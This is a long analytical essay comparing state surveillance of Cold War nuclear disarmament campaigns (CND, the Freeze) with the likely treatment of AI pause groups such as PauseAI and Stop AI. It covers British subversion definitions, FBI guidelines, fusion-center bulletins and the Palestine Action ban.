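# How National Security Agencies Have Treated Campaigns Against Strategic Technologies, and What This Implies for AI Pause Advocacy

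## The movements, the agencies and the surviving records

Since 1945, people in many countries have organised against nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and their governments' security agencies have kept files on them. Officers opened campaigners' mail, placed informants in their meetings, briefed journalists against them and, in 1985, sank a protest ship. Much of this is public because legislators, journalists, courts and a few former officers forced the records out. Since 2023, new campaigners have asked governments to halt or slow the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which officials in Washington and Beijing regard as decisive in their rivalry. The nuclear campaigns are the longest precedent for how states treat opponents of such a technology. How well that precedent supports a forecast depends partly on which records survive.

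### What makes a technology strategic

A technology is strategic when a government treats it as decisive in its competition with rival states. An early lead may compound, as when profits from one generation of jet engines fund the next. The technology may benefit a whole economy or army, so that no single firm gains enough to fund it. Or one country may rely on another for supply and fear an embargo. In each case officials conclude that the market will not protect the state's interest, and they intervene with money, secrecy or export controls. Governments developed nuclear weapons this way from the start. Private companies develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, and governments have only recently begun to intervene in it in these ways.

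If campaigners stop one country's missile programme while a rival's continues, the rival gains, whatever the campaigners intended. No foreign government gains in this way when protesters stop a bypass. The rival therefore has a motive to help the missile campaigners, and counterintelligence officers, whose job is to find hostile help, have a reason to look for it. Secrecy adds to the suspicion, because demonstrators who gather outside classified sites and ask for classified information can look like spies. These concerns justify asking whether a rival is involved, but they are not evidence that one is, and agencies have often treated them as if they were.

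### Four waves of nuclear protest

In March 1950 a committee of the World Peace Congress met in Stockholm under the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Communist, and issued an appeal to outlaw atomic weapons. Organisers claimed some 500 million signatures, many from the Soviet bloc, where refusing to sign was risky. Western suspicion that Moscow backed the congress was correct in this case.

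The test-ban campaigns of 1957 to 1963 grew instead out of fear of fallout, as parents and scientists worried about radioactive strontium in milk. In the United States, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) formed in 1957, and the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists in 1958. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) began in Britain the same year and wanted Britain to give up its bomb whatever other countries did. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they went on testing underground.

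Opposition to nuclear power in the 1970s was more local. In 1975, farmers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, West Germany. In 1977, police arrested 1,414 people at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and a police grenade killed a demonstrator at the Creys-Malville reactor in France. This wave was the closest of the four to an ordinary land-use dispute, though in France a single state body was responsible for both reactors and warhead research.

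The last wave of protest was a response to NATO's decision in December 1979 to base 572 new American missiles in Western Europe. In the United States, the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a Freeze, in which both superpowers would stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time, and about a million people rallied in New York in June 1982. The Reagan administration suspected Soviet involvement. In Britain, more than 200,000 people joined CND's march on 22 October 1983, according to Special Branch Files, a website that publishes police documents on protest groups.

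### AI pause advocacy

AI pause advocacy is organised campaigning to halt or limit the development of more capable AI until conditions on safety or consent are met. It began with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute did not object to other AI research or to products already on the market. The letter has drawn 31,810 signatures, but no laboratory paused.

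Two months later Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht. The group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, and the Future of Life Institute is now its largest single funder. PauseAI wants far more than a six-month pause. PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty among all UN member states and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. The agency would have to approve every large training run, and would allow a general system more powerful than GPT-4 only if its safety could be guaranteed. One test of "more powerful" is 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations in training. Inspectors would enforce these rules by tracking chips, visiting data centers, monitoring energy use and encouraging whistleblowers. PauseAI concedes that controlling such systems may be impossible,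 and holds that in that case nobody should ever train them.

Stop AI split from PauseAI over whether to break the law. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation Pause AI US, told Goldman that she expelled Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. The two men started Stop AI in 2024. Its proposal asks governments to ban general-purpose AI permanently, destroy every existing model at or above GPT-4's level and disband companies devoted solely to building such models. Members block the entrances of AI companies and hope to draw 3.5 per cent of the population into peaceful protest, a threshold taken from research on campaigns against tyrannical governments. They hold that no experiment could show such a system to be safe forever, so their proposed ban has no condition for ending it, which puts the group at the edge of pause advocacy as defined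 here. Stop AI and PauseAI both renounce violence. When a man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, both condemned the attack and said the suspect, who had posted in their online forums, had never been a member.

The superintelligence statement has the widest backing. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates it to 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's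 national security adviser Susan Rice and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. A poll put public support for waiting at 64 per cent, though the figure warrants some caution because the institute commissioned the poll itself.

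By 2026 the demand had reached Congress. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. The office's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems able to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Officials once used nearly the same words about protesters. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one, based mainly on the risk of human extinction.

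The street movement grew at the same time. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that two people attended PauseAI's first British protest, in 2023, and that tens of thousands signed up within days in September 2026 after news of AI agents hacking companies. On 20 October a coalition that included the Sunrise Movement, Public Citizen and National Nurses United backed a walkout under the slogan "Freeze AI Now" (Irreplaceable, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*), using the same word, "freeze", as Forsberg's campaign.

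Opposition to data centers overlaps with all this, but its supporters mostly complain about power bills and server farms near their homes. In the November 2026 elections, 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centers went against the industry. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, interprets the result as a vote for pausing AI itself, but he founded a group that campaigns on AI risk, and the measures were about data centers. He makes a stronger technical point, which is that people could still train new models on existing chips during a moratorium on new data centers. He and a team of 26 researchers would instead stop production of chips that can train AI and produce chips that can only run approved models. They estimate that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 per cent of the chips already in use.

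Opposition to data centers and advocacy for an AI pause overlap. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in March 2026, describes a halt to construction as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Still, a security official can view a resident who opposes a server farm much like one who opposes a bypass, at least until local refusals add up to a national limit on computing power. Pause campaigners ask for that limit from the start and have to say what happens with China. PauseAI proposes a global treaty, which makes its position similar to the Freeze's, although it also urges individual countries to act immediately. Stop AI intends to win in the United States first and then help Chinese and Russian citizens resist their own governments. That approach is closer to CND's unilateralism and easier to portray as helping a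 rival.

### The agencies and their remits

Six agencies recur in the nuclear cases.

| Agency | Country | Formal remit |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | United States | Enforces federal criminal law and runs counterintelligence at home, under the Attorney General |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | United States | Gathers intelligence abroad; since 1947 the law has denied it police powers and internal-security functions |
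| MI5 (the Security Service) | Britain | Protects the state against espionage, sabotage and subversion; has no power of arrest and had no statute until 1989 |
| Special Branch | Britain | Police officers who gathered intelligence on political groups, assisted MI5 and made arrests |
| Directorate-General for External Security (DGSE) | France | Gathers intelligence and runs covert operations outside France, under the defence minister |
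| Ministry for State Security (Stasi) | East Germany, 1950–1990 | Secret police and foreign intelligence service in one, at the orders of the ruling party |

No Western agency's remit covered peaceful opposition to a weapon. An officer who wanted to watch a lawful peace group first had to class it as subversive, foreign-directed or likely to commit crimes, as MI5 did with CND. In the United States the threshold rose in 1976, when the Attorney General issued guidelines that required specific facts pointing to violence and crime before the FBI could open a full domestic security investigation. Separate, looser rules applied to suspected foreign links, so it was useful to class a group as foreign-directed. Greenpeace's *Rainbow Warrior*, which French agents sank in 1985, was in Auckland harbour and therefore within the area covered by the DGSE, France's foreign intelligence service. The Stasi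 needed no such justification, because the party's interest was sufficient grounds to act.

### Where the evidence comes from

American records began to become public in the 1970s. In 1971 burglars took files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed them to newspapers. In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. President Ford appointed a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, which investigated only the CIA's activities inside the United States. A Senate committee under Frank Church could compel testimony and also examined the FBI and the National Security Agency. Its reports of 1975 and 1976 quote the agencies' internal memoranda at length. No inquiry of that depth covers the Freeze, so historians of the 1980s rely on documents released piecemeal.

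Many of those releases come through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. The Black Vault's *FBI Files on the Anti-War Movement*, a private collection, holds 2,904 pages on the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker peace organisation. That figure counts only the pages the FBI released, so it is weak evidence of how closely agents watched the group. Private collections also contain errors. The entry for the writer Edward Abbey, for example, carries the description of Jane Addams, the peace campaigner listed after him.

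The Reagan Library in California keeps the White House files. Its *Soviet Active Measures* (2009) lists folders, including three titled "Active Measures and Nuclear Freeze" that run from July 1982 to January 1983. "Active measures" was the Soviet term for covert influence work abroad, so the titles show that National Security Council staff filed the American freeze campaign under Soviet influence. Any conclusions the staff reached would be in the documents themselves, and researchers must still request any folder that the archivists have not yet opened.

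British files reach the public more slowly, and MI5 is exempt from the country's freedom of information law. In 2006 the journalist Solomon Hughes instead asked the Metropolitan Police and the Home Office for Special Branch papers on CND. They released overlapping sets, each filling gaps in the other. The papers cover the march of October 1983 and a youth meeting of nine people in Haringey, north London. Since 2015 the Undercover Policing Inquiry has added sworn testimony from officers who lived under false names among protest groups in England and Wales from 1968 onwards, and from the people they deceived.

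East Germany is the exception because the state collapsed. Citizens occupied Stasi offices in the winter of 1989–90 while officers were still shredding records, and a 1991 law opened about 111 kilometres of files to the people named in them.

### Three biases in the record

Agencies have destroyed some of their records and withheld others. The Church Committee found that the FBI had a "Do Not File" procedure for memoranda on its burglaries, so that officials could discard them without trace. MI5 destroyed many of its subversion files in the 1990s. The Stasi's foreign branch, which dealt with Western peace groups, shredded most of its papers in 1990, so the surviving archive contains much more on dissidents in East Germany than on influence abroad. When the FBI refused to release some records on CND and referred 15 pages to the State Department, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank,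 inferred that the material was much more recent than the Cold War. That may be right, but agencies also cite "sources and methods" when withholding very old papers.

Files also reflect the questions that superiors asked. Cathy Massiter, an MI5 officer who worked on CND, said that pressure on the service grew after Michael Heseltine became defence secretary in January 1983. More reports on Communists in CND after that date could reflect more Communists or only more demand for such reports. Likewise, a historian who reads only the Reagan folders will see the Freeze as a question about Moscow and find little about the church halls and town meetings where most of its supporters joined. Officers also had their careers to consider, and Special Branch Files warns that "what police officers report to their superiors is not necessarily true".

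The third distortion comes from how cases reach the public. The Media burglary, Massiter's appearance on Channel 4 in March 1985 and the arrest of two French agents in New Zealand each exposed an operation that had gone wrong or an officer who had lost faith in it. Even the Cato Institute, which has pursued these records, writes that the spying on CND came to light only decades later, although Massiter had described it on national television. An official who decides that a group is harmless and opens no file leaves almost nothing to find, and so does an informant who is never unmasked. The first gap makes agencies look more intrusive than they were, and the second makes them look clumsier. There is no good way to estimate which gap is larger. The problem is worse for AI pause groups, the oldest of which dates from 2023, because any files on them remain closed and the evidence so far comes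 only from journalists, courts and leakers.

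## Subversion, extremism and lawful dissent

The categories that allow an officer to open a file are mostly public, even when the files are secret. For most of the Cold War, Britain used "subversion". It now relies on "terrorism", as Parliament defined it in 2000, and American agencies write about "domestic violent extremists". Officers placed peaceful campaigners in these categories because they took something lawful, such as a Communist friend or a rude post about data centers, as a sign that something worse was nearby.

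### The British definition of 1975

On 26 February 1975 the House of Lords debated "subversive and extremist elements in our society", a motion listed in Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament, under the name of Lord Chalfont, an independent peer. Lord Harris of Greenwich, a Labour Home Office minister, gave the government's definition of subversion. The definition had no basis in statute, but ministers of both parties were still repeating it eleven years later.

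Harris required both that the activity "threaten the safety or well-being of the State" and that the people behind it intend "to undermine or overthrow Parliamentary democracy by political, industrial or violent means".

The threat condition is loose. A spy ring threatens the safety of the state, but a long strike or a quarrel with an ally might threaten its well-being, and Harris did not say how serious or imminent the harm must be. CND's main demand met this condition almost automatically for a government that thought nuclear weapons essential to national survival.

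The ordinary campaigner's protection therefore rests on intention. Someone who tries to persuade voters and MPs that Britain should give up nuclear weapons is using parliamentary democracy and has no wish to end it. Merlyn Rees, the Labour Home Secretary, told the Commons that intention was the essence of any definition (Hansard, 1978). But officers could see only what people did and had to guess what they intended, usually from the company they kept. The word "undermine" makes it even easier to guess that a campaigner's intent is subversive, because overthrowing Parliament takes some recognisable act, whereas a minister facing a hard campaign may honestly feel undermined.

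The list of means includes violence, but "or" joins it to political and industrial action, so a person could count as subversive without breaking any law. MPs tried to change this. Lord Denning, a judge who reported on the security service in the early 1960s, had limited subversion to unlawful means. When the Labour MP Hugh Jenkins asked Rees to adopt Denning's definition and stop treating lawful activity as subversive, Rees complained about Jenkins's phrase "the secret police". Leon Brittan, a later Conservative Home Secretary, also declined to return to Denning's definition, according to Hansard. In December 1986 another MP asked Douglas Hurd to confirm at least that the term did not cover "views that are unacceptable to a particular Government". Hansard (1986) records that Hurd replied by reading out the 1975 wording.

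There was a respectable reason to refuse a test of lawfulness. The Communist Party of Great Britain was legal and took money from Moscow, and a service that waited for a crime would have had to ignore it. But without that test, the only limit left was intention, which officers could not observe. The definition also affected whose letters and telephone calls the state could intercept. According to Hansard, when an MP asked what "subversive" meant in the government's report on intercepting communications, the Home Secretary, William Whitelaw, gave the same definition.

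### CND and a letter to the newspaper

CND is a good test of the definition because MI5 changed its view of the group while the group's aim stayed the same. MI5 first labelled it "communist controlled" and in the 1970s changed this to "communist penetrated". *Spying on the CND* (Cutcher, 2016) reports that MI5 no longer listed CND as subversive by 1981.

"Communist controlled" is a claim about intention. If the party runs CND, then CND's aims are the party's aims, whatever most members believe, and CND meets the definition. "Communist penetrated" means only that some members have purposes of their own, which might make those members subversive but cannot make the organisation subversive. Taking CND off the list was therefore correct under Harris's definition, and it should have narrowed the inquiry to a small number of Communists and Trotskyists.

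Instead the inquiry grew, under the political pressure that Cathy Massiter described. The weaker label made this easier. An officer who believes that a party controls a group can study the party, but one who believes that unknown party members have penetrated the group has a reason to look at everyone in it.

Ministers described the system differently. In October 1986 Jenkins, by then in the House of Lords, asked whether the secret services kept files on CND members and whether MI5 had ever categorised CND as subversive. The Earl of Caithness would not comment on either question, but he said that peaceful campaigning about nuclear disarmament "cannot constitute subversion" and that a member need not fear surveillance unless "his own actions and intentions" brought him within the definition of subversion (Hansard, 1986).

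Madeleine Haigh's experience was hard to reconcile with that assurance. In 1981 Haigh, a CND supporter, wrote to her local newspaper to protest against the cancellation of an anti-nuclear event in Worcester. Soon afterwards two policemen visited her and said they were investigating a mail-order fraud. When she rang the local police station, officers denied knowing about the men or the fraud. She kept asking for 18 months before Philip Knights, the Chief Constable of the West Midlands, admitted that Special Branch had been involved.

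The letter came nowhere near meeting the 1975 definition. It threatened no state, and its author wanted an event to go ahead. When Knights defended the visit on the BBC years later, he did not claim otherwise. Cutcher quotes him as saying that police believed CND had links to the Communist Party, that they assumed some people in it had subversion as their main aim, and that Haigh "might develop into a Communist Party member". This reasoning required police to guess that the letter showed an interest in extreme politics, that this interest would lead her to join the party, and that membership would lead her to plot against Parliament. Caithness spoke of a person's own actions and intentions, whereas Knights was investigating what Haigh might one day join.

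The police showed more restraint when the law set a test they had to apply. In June 1984 a CND march coincided with President Reagan's visit to London, and Home Office officials discussed banning it. The police expected more than 100,000 marchers, nearly all of them reasonable, and advised that the threat to public order was not serious enough to give them legal grounds for a ban. Downing Street accepted their judgment. The label "subversive" had no comparable test. No statute defined it, no court heard disputes about it, and the Home Office would not confirm who was listed as subversive.

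### When the FBI may open an inquiry

American rules, by contrast, focused less on disloyalty and more on the evidence an agent needs before starting an investigation. Defending Rights & Dissent's *Can the FBI Spy on the First Amendment?* (2026), a briefing from a civil liberties group, traces the first attempt at reform to 1924, when Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone disbanded an intelligence division that had helped run mass raids on the left. The FBI regained its domestic intelligence role in the run-up to the Second World War and kept it, largely unchecked, until the scandals of the 1970s.

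Attorney General Edward Levi then wrote the 1976 guidelines, which allowed a full investigation only when "specific and articulable" facts gave reason to believe that a person or group was, or might be, involved in violence that broke federal law. Agents with only an allegation could make a preliminary inquiry for 90 days, mostly by checking existing records and public sources. Levi also told officials to weigh how grave, likely and immediate the harm was against the danger to privacy and free expression. Haigh's letter would not have supported even a preliminary inquiry, because nobody had alleged any violence. Three of Levi's successors lowered the threshold.

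| Year | Attorney General | What the agent needed | What the agent could then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Edward Levi | Specific facts pointing to violence that breaks federal law | Open a full investigation |
| 1983 | William French Smith | A "reasonable indication" that two or more people pursue political or social goals through violence and crime | Open a full investigation of the group |
| 2002 | John Ashcroft | The purpose of detecting or preventing terrorism, with no sign of a crime | Attend public events and search the internet for leads |
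| 2008 | Michael Mukasey | An authorised purpose and no particular factual basis | Open an "assessment", with interviews, informants and physical surveillance |

The 2008 change matters most because it lets agents use informants and physical surveillance in an assessment to find out whether there is anything to suspect. Previously, these methods were used on people already under some suspicion.

One surviving protection is that the FBI may not open an investigation "solely" on the basis of speech that the First Amendment protects. This protection is weak, since any second reason satisfies it and "preventing terrorism" is always available. Defending Rights & Dissent quotes the FBI's answer that it investigates violence, including by people who "hijack" legitimate protest. Christopher Wray, its former director, repeatedly said that its cases were "properly predicated", meaning that they rested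 on sufficient facts. Both statements may be true of full investigations, but they offer little reassurance about assessments, which the FBI can open without such facts.

Police in cities with stricter rules can also work under the federal ones, because the FBI's 280 Joint Terrorism Task Forces deputise local officers as counterterrorism agents. These officers typically follow the Attorney General's guidelines instead of their own departments' rules.

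### "Anti-tech violent extremism"

On 25 September 2025 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), a strategy against "domestic terrorism and political violence" that gives the task forces a central role. A memorandum cannot create a crime, and no federal law lets the government outlaw a purely domestic group. But a president can tell investigators where to look, and since 2008 they have needed very little to start. Defending Rights & Dissent calls NSPM-7 a blueprint for turning counterterrorism against Trump's opponents. The group campaigns on this subject and its reading is hostile, but it supports the charge with a comparison that anyone can check. Older strategies listed both left-wing and right-wing extremists, while the administration's 2026 strategy kept the left-wing and anarchist categories and dropped the right-wing ones.

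In May 2026 *WIRED* obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, the offices where federal, state and local police share intelligence. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* describes them as evidence that police had turned their attention to "anti-technology extremists" as hostility to AI grew. Journalists quote the label sometimes with the word "violent" and sometimes without. "Anti-tech violent extremist" describes somebody who attacks people or property, but without "violent" the phrase could describe anyone who wants AI banned.

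Gizmodo connects the reports to NSPM-7, under which hostility to America or to capitalism counts as a marker of domestic terrorism. Neither marker concerns technology, but it is easy to call people anti-capitalist when they want to halt the main investment of America's largest companies. Trump has gone further and cast opponents of AI as agents of China, according to Raw Story's *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (2026).

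The clearest example of the category in use is a bulletin that analysts at the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside Philadelphia's police department, sent to police agencies across the country in December 2025. Sledge and Biddle (2026) published it in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*. The analysts wrote that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers, but acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans" to do so in the area. Their evidence came from news reports and social media, and included a user who wanted to "burn down" data centers, a Facebook meme and references to the war on thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. They also noted that three planned sites in the region could attract protests.

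According to Sledge and Biddle, the analysts called "disruptive First Amendment activity" an "indicator" of risk from violent extremists. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a slightly different passage, in which opposition to the sites could take the form of vandalism, protests or "more disruptive First Amendment activity". Forecasting loud protests is ordinary police planning, but calling protest an indicator treats it as evidence of coming violence, and officers who learn to read noisy meetings that way will find such evidence often. Both passages put constitutionally protected activity in a warning about extremists, though the "indicator" wording is the more serious fault. It also contradicts the federal definition, since the FBI and Homeland Security have said that political activism and strong rhetoric alone do not make anyone a violent extremist.

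Pennsylvania had made a similar mistake before. In 2010 Governor Ed Rendell apologised after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for alarming reports on groups that included opponents of gas fracking. In the current dispute, officials have removed or arrested speakers at data center hearings in at least six states, according to a *WIRED* count repeated by the *Miami Herald*. Nobody has shown that the bulletins caused any of those removals.

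### Palestine Action

Palestine Action is a harder case than CND, whose marchers were so overwhelmingly peaceful that it is easy to say officers overreached. Since 2020 its members have attacked companies they associate with Israel's military, above all the British arm of the Israeli defence firm Elbit Systems. On 20 June 2025 three of them broke into RAF Brize Norton, an air force base, and damaged two military planes with spray paint. The Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, confirmed the same day that she would ban the group as a terrorist organisation. Both Houses of Parliament approved the ban, which took effect on 5 July.

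The Terrorism Act 2000, as set out in the Court of Appeal's *Ammori v SSHD* (2026), defines terrorism as using or threatening action to influence the government or intimidate the public, for a political, racial or ideological cause. The action can be serious violence, but it can also be "serious damage to property" that endangers nobody. The American definition of domestic terrorism covers only acts dangerous to human life. A British ban on a group also affects people who have damaged nothing. Belonging to the group or inviting support for it is punishable by up to 14 years in prison, and displaying something that suggests support is punishable by up to six months.

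Government analysts counted three incidents as terrorism, at a Thales site in Glasgow in 2022 and at Instro Precision in Kent and Elbit in Bristol in 2024. They reported that activists in Bristol used violence and weapons against guards and police. Huda Ammori, the co-founder who is challenging the ban, has never disputed that the group was "concerned in terrorism" as the Act defines it. Her lawyers argue that the ban is disproportionate because only three of the group's 385 actions in five years met the definition, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). Officials told Cooper that 28 of its 158 actions since August 2024 had caused significant damage. These figures are compatible because the group often damaged property but seldom did enough damage to count as terrorism. Officials also told Cooper that they knew of no earlier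 ban based on serious damage to property.

In February 2026 three High Court judges ruled the ban unlawful because the group's terrorist acts had "not yet reached the level, scale and persistence" that would justify it. They left the ban in force while the government appealed. On 15 June the Court of Appeal reversed their decision.

The two courts agreed on most of the facts, and neither accepted that Palestine Action was non-violent. The group worked through secret cells, and its manual advised readers on sledgehammers and on avoiding arrest. The courts disagreed about what a minister may consider and how far judges should defer to her. The High Court looked at the terrorist acts committed so far. The Court of Appeal looked at everything the group did, the rising seriousness of its attacks and the risk ahead, and gave Cooper wide latitude because assessing such risks was her job. It accepted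 that the ban would have a "chilling effect" on people who support the Palestinian cause and fear arrest, but held that other considerations outweighed this. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the judges could not identify a less intrusive measure that would have worked. Green, in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, objects that an already broad law now comes with broad ministerial powers.

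Ammori appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case on 4 and 5 November 2026, partly in private, and reserved judgment. The ban stays in force until the court rules.

The ban on Palestine Action has had a large effect on the group's supporters. Police made more than 3,600 arrests linked to support for the group in the year to June 2026, over a third of all terrorism arrests in Britain since the attacks of 11 September 2001 (Tobin, 2026, *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court*). The total has since passed 4,000. Cooper's advisers had expected the severe penalties to "deter rather than embolden individuals". The penalties may have deterred many people who stayed at home, but not the thousands who went out ready to face arrest.

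The Act's definition of terrorism is not limited to attacks on arms factories. It also covers action designed seriously to disrupt an electronic system, so someone who wrecked a data center's servers to force Parliament into an AI pause could meet the definition in two ways without hurting anyone. If the Home Secretary then banned their group, a supporter who had no part in the attack could commit an offence by holding up its placard. Stop AI's blockades fall short of this because its members obstruct doors without breaking anything. British campaigners still have a strong practical reason to keep saboteurs out, because the penalties would fall on other supporters too.

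### The argument for asking

Knights summed up the agencies' case as "Unless you inquire, you don't find out", and it is a serious argument. Theodore Kaczynski killed three people with home-made bombs in a campaign against industrial technology that lasted until the mid-1990s. In Indianapolis, someone fired 13 shots at the home of a city councillor who had backed a data center and left a note reading "No data centers", the Miami Herald reports. The man whom police suspect of trying to firebomb Sam Altman's house had posted in PauseAI's online forum. Attackers may well pass through lawful movements on their way to violence, and police who wait for specific facts before inquiring may have none until an attack happens.

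Even where violence exists, the argument holds only if inquiry can separate the few dangerous people from everyone else, which is difficult when they are so rare. Suppose that one in a thousand of the 200,000 people on CND's march in October 1983 had been dangerous, far more than anyone ever found, and that an inquiry judged nine people in ten correctly. It would catch 180 of the 200 dangerous marchers and wrongly flag 19,980 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be dangerous. These rates are invented, but any realistic ones give a similar result. The same problem applies to opponents of data centers, who have formed hundreds of groups in 42 states.

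Lawful dissent also depends on people being able to ask questions without much trouble or risk. Two officers lied to Haigh on her doorstep, and she spent a year and a half finding out who they were. She concluded that the state would turn on anyone who looked too effective at challenging its policy. People who hear such stories may decide not to write to the newspaper, and they won't appear in police files.

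The larger problem is that the argument has no stopping point. The BBC reporter Peter Taylor asked Knights whether he himself would have been a legitimate person to investigate if he had gone on a CND demonstration in the early 1980s, and Knights agreed that he would. Knights justified investigating on the grounds that police did not know who was subversive, which applies most strongly to the people they know least about. Finding no threat could not end the inquiry either. Cutcher notes that Special Branch's own report on the October 1983 march found that the "vast majority" of those present were pacifists with no extremist leanings and that the few extremists had little or no effect. Special Branch was assessing CND's next big march within months, because a harmless crowd one year does not prove that the next year's will be harmless.

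Levi's 1976 rules limited investigations by requiring agents to start from an allegation or a fact about violence. They would not have left the police in Philadelphia uninformed. Under such a rule, a post about burning down data centers is a reason to find out who wrote it and whether they meant it, but a joke about *Dune* or a plan to protest at a building site is not. Officers are right that this rule would miss an attacker who gives no warning. But keeping files on the law-abiding people around the attacker would probably not reveal the attacker either, while a guard at the data center's gate might spot them.

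## Surveillance and infiltration

Levi's 1976 rules governed when an agent could open an inquiry, but how far it then reached into campaigners' lives depended on the method. *Protection of the Agency Against Threats of Violence*, a chapter of the Rockefeller Commission's 1975 report, lists three degrees of intrusion that Richard Helms, CIA director from 1966 to 1973, described to the commission's investigators. To "monitor" a group was to attend its public meetings and hear what any citizen there would hear. To "infiltrate" it was to join and appear to support its aims. To "penetrate" it was to gain a position of leadership or influence over what it did.

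Helms's terms don't cover everything agencies did. Officers also intercepted letters and telephone calls, and kept files in which a remark at a rally stayed under the speaker's name for decades. The agencies' sources inside groups were either informants, who are civilians and often genuine members, or undercover officers, who are police or intelligence employees with false identities. Either can become an agent provocateur by urging or committing acts that discredit the group or expose it to arrest.

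### Counting the coaches

Special Branch mostly monitored CND's marches openly. Before demonstrators formed a "Human Chain" between the American and Soviet embassies in London on 16 July 1983, Special Branches around the country sent in estimates of how many people would travel. Cutcher lists about 100 from Hertfordshire, one coach from Oxford and two from Devon. One officer reported the make, registration number and operator of a bus carrying 31 people, and another reported the name of the person who had booked a coach. About 7,000 people demonstrated. Police arrested one person for "insulting behaviour", a streaker who may have had nothing to do with the protest.

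The report on the national march of 22 October 1983 was 14 pages long. Its author summarised each speech and the crowd's reaction, and remarked on the small number of "non-white faces" without explaining why that mattered. A 33-page appendix listed placards, slogans and the organisations present, including the Royal Court Theatre and the West Oxford Woodcraft Folk, a children's group.

The size of a march is one of the most important things for police to know, because it determines how many officers to deploy and which roads to close. Special Branch forecast 50,000 to 70,000 people. CND expected up to 200,000, and slightly more than that came. Police would have had a much better forecast if they had telephoned CND and accepted its estimate. Special Branch did judge the mood correctly, and before the June 1984 march it predicted a "massive but peaceful event". It did not need the lists of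 children's groups and theatres to make that prediction.

Police have good reason to send officers to a march of 200,000 people, and CND's stewards cooperated with them. Recording who hired a coach is different, because it goes beyond counting the crowd and collects information about a named person who has done nothing wrong.

### How the study of CND grew

In 1981, Cathy Massiter took charge of MI5's inquiry into left-wing influence within the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND). The Guardian's *The spymasters who broke their own rules* (1985) published her testimony from a Channel 4 film that the broadcasting regulator was still refusing to show. MI5 no longer listed CND as subversive, so she was supposed to study only the Communists and Trotskyists within it, and she thought that limited inquiry was legitimate.

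Massiter blamed questions from Whitehall for the growth of her work on CND. Officials wanted to know how many subversives sat on its national council. To count them, MI5 had to identify and check every council member, and repeat this after each annual conference. As she put it, "you had to be able to answer questions on the non subversive elements". CND took about half of her time in the first year or two and all of it by the end, although in her view the threat of subversion had not grown.

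The journalist Nick Davies described a more deliberate practice in *Hidden world of the secret services* (1985). He wrote that MI5 officers commonly found one subversive in a group they had no right to study and used that person as a pretext for studying the rest. They reached the Scottish miners' union through its Communist president, Mick McGahey. In Davies's account, the Thatcher government wanted CND watched, and the Communists and Trotskyists were Massiter's pretext from the start. Her own words in the Guardian transcript fit a milder account, in which political pressure stretched an inquiry that had begun properly, but the files would look much the same in either case.

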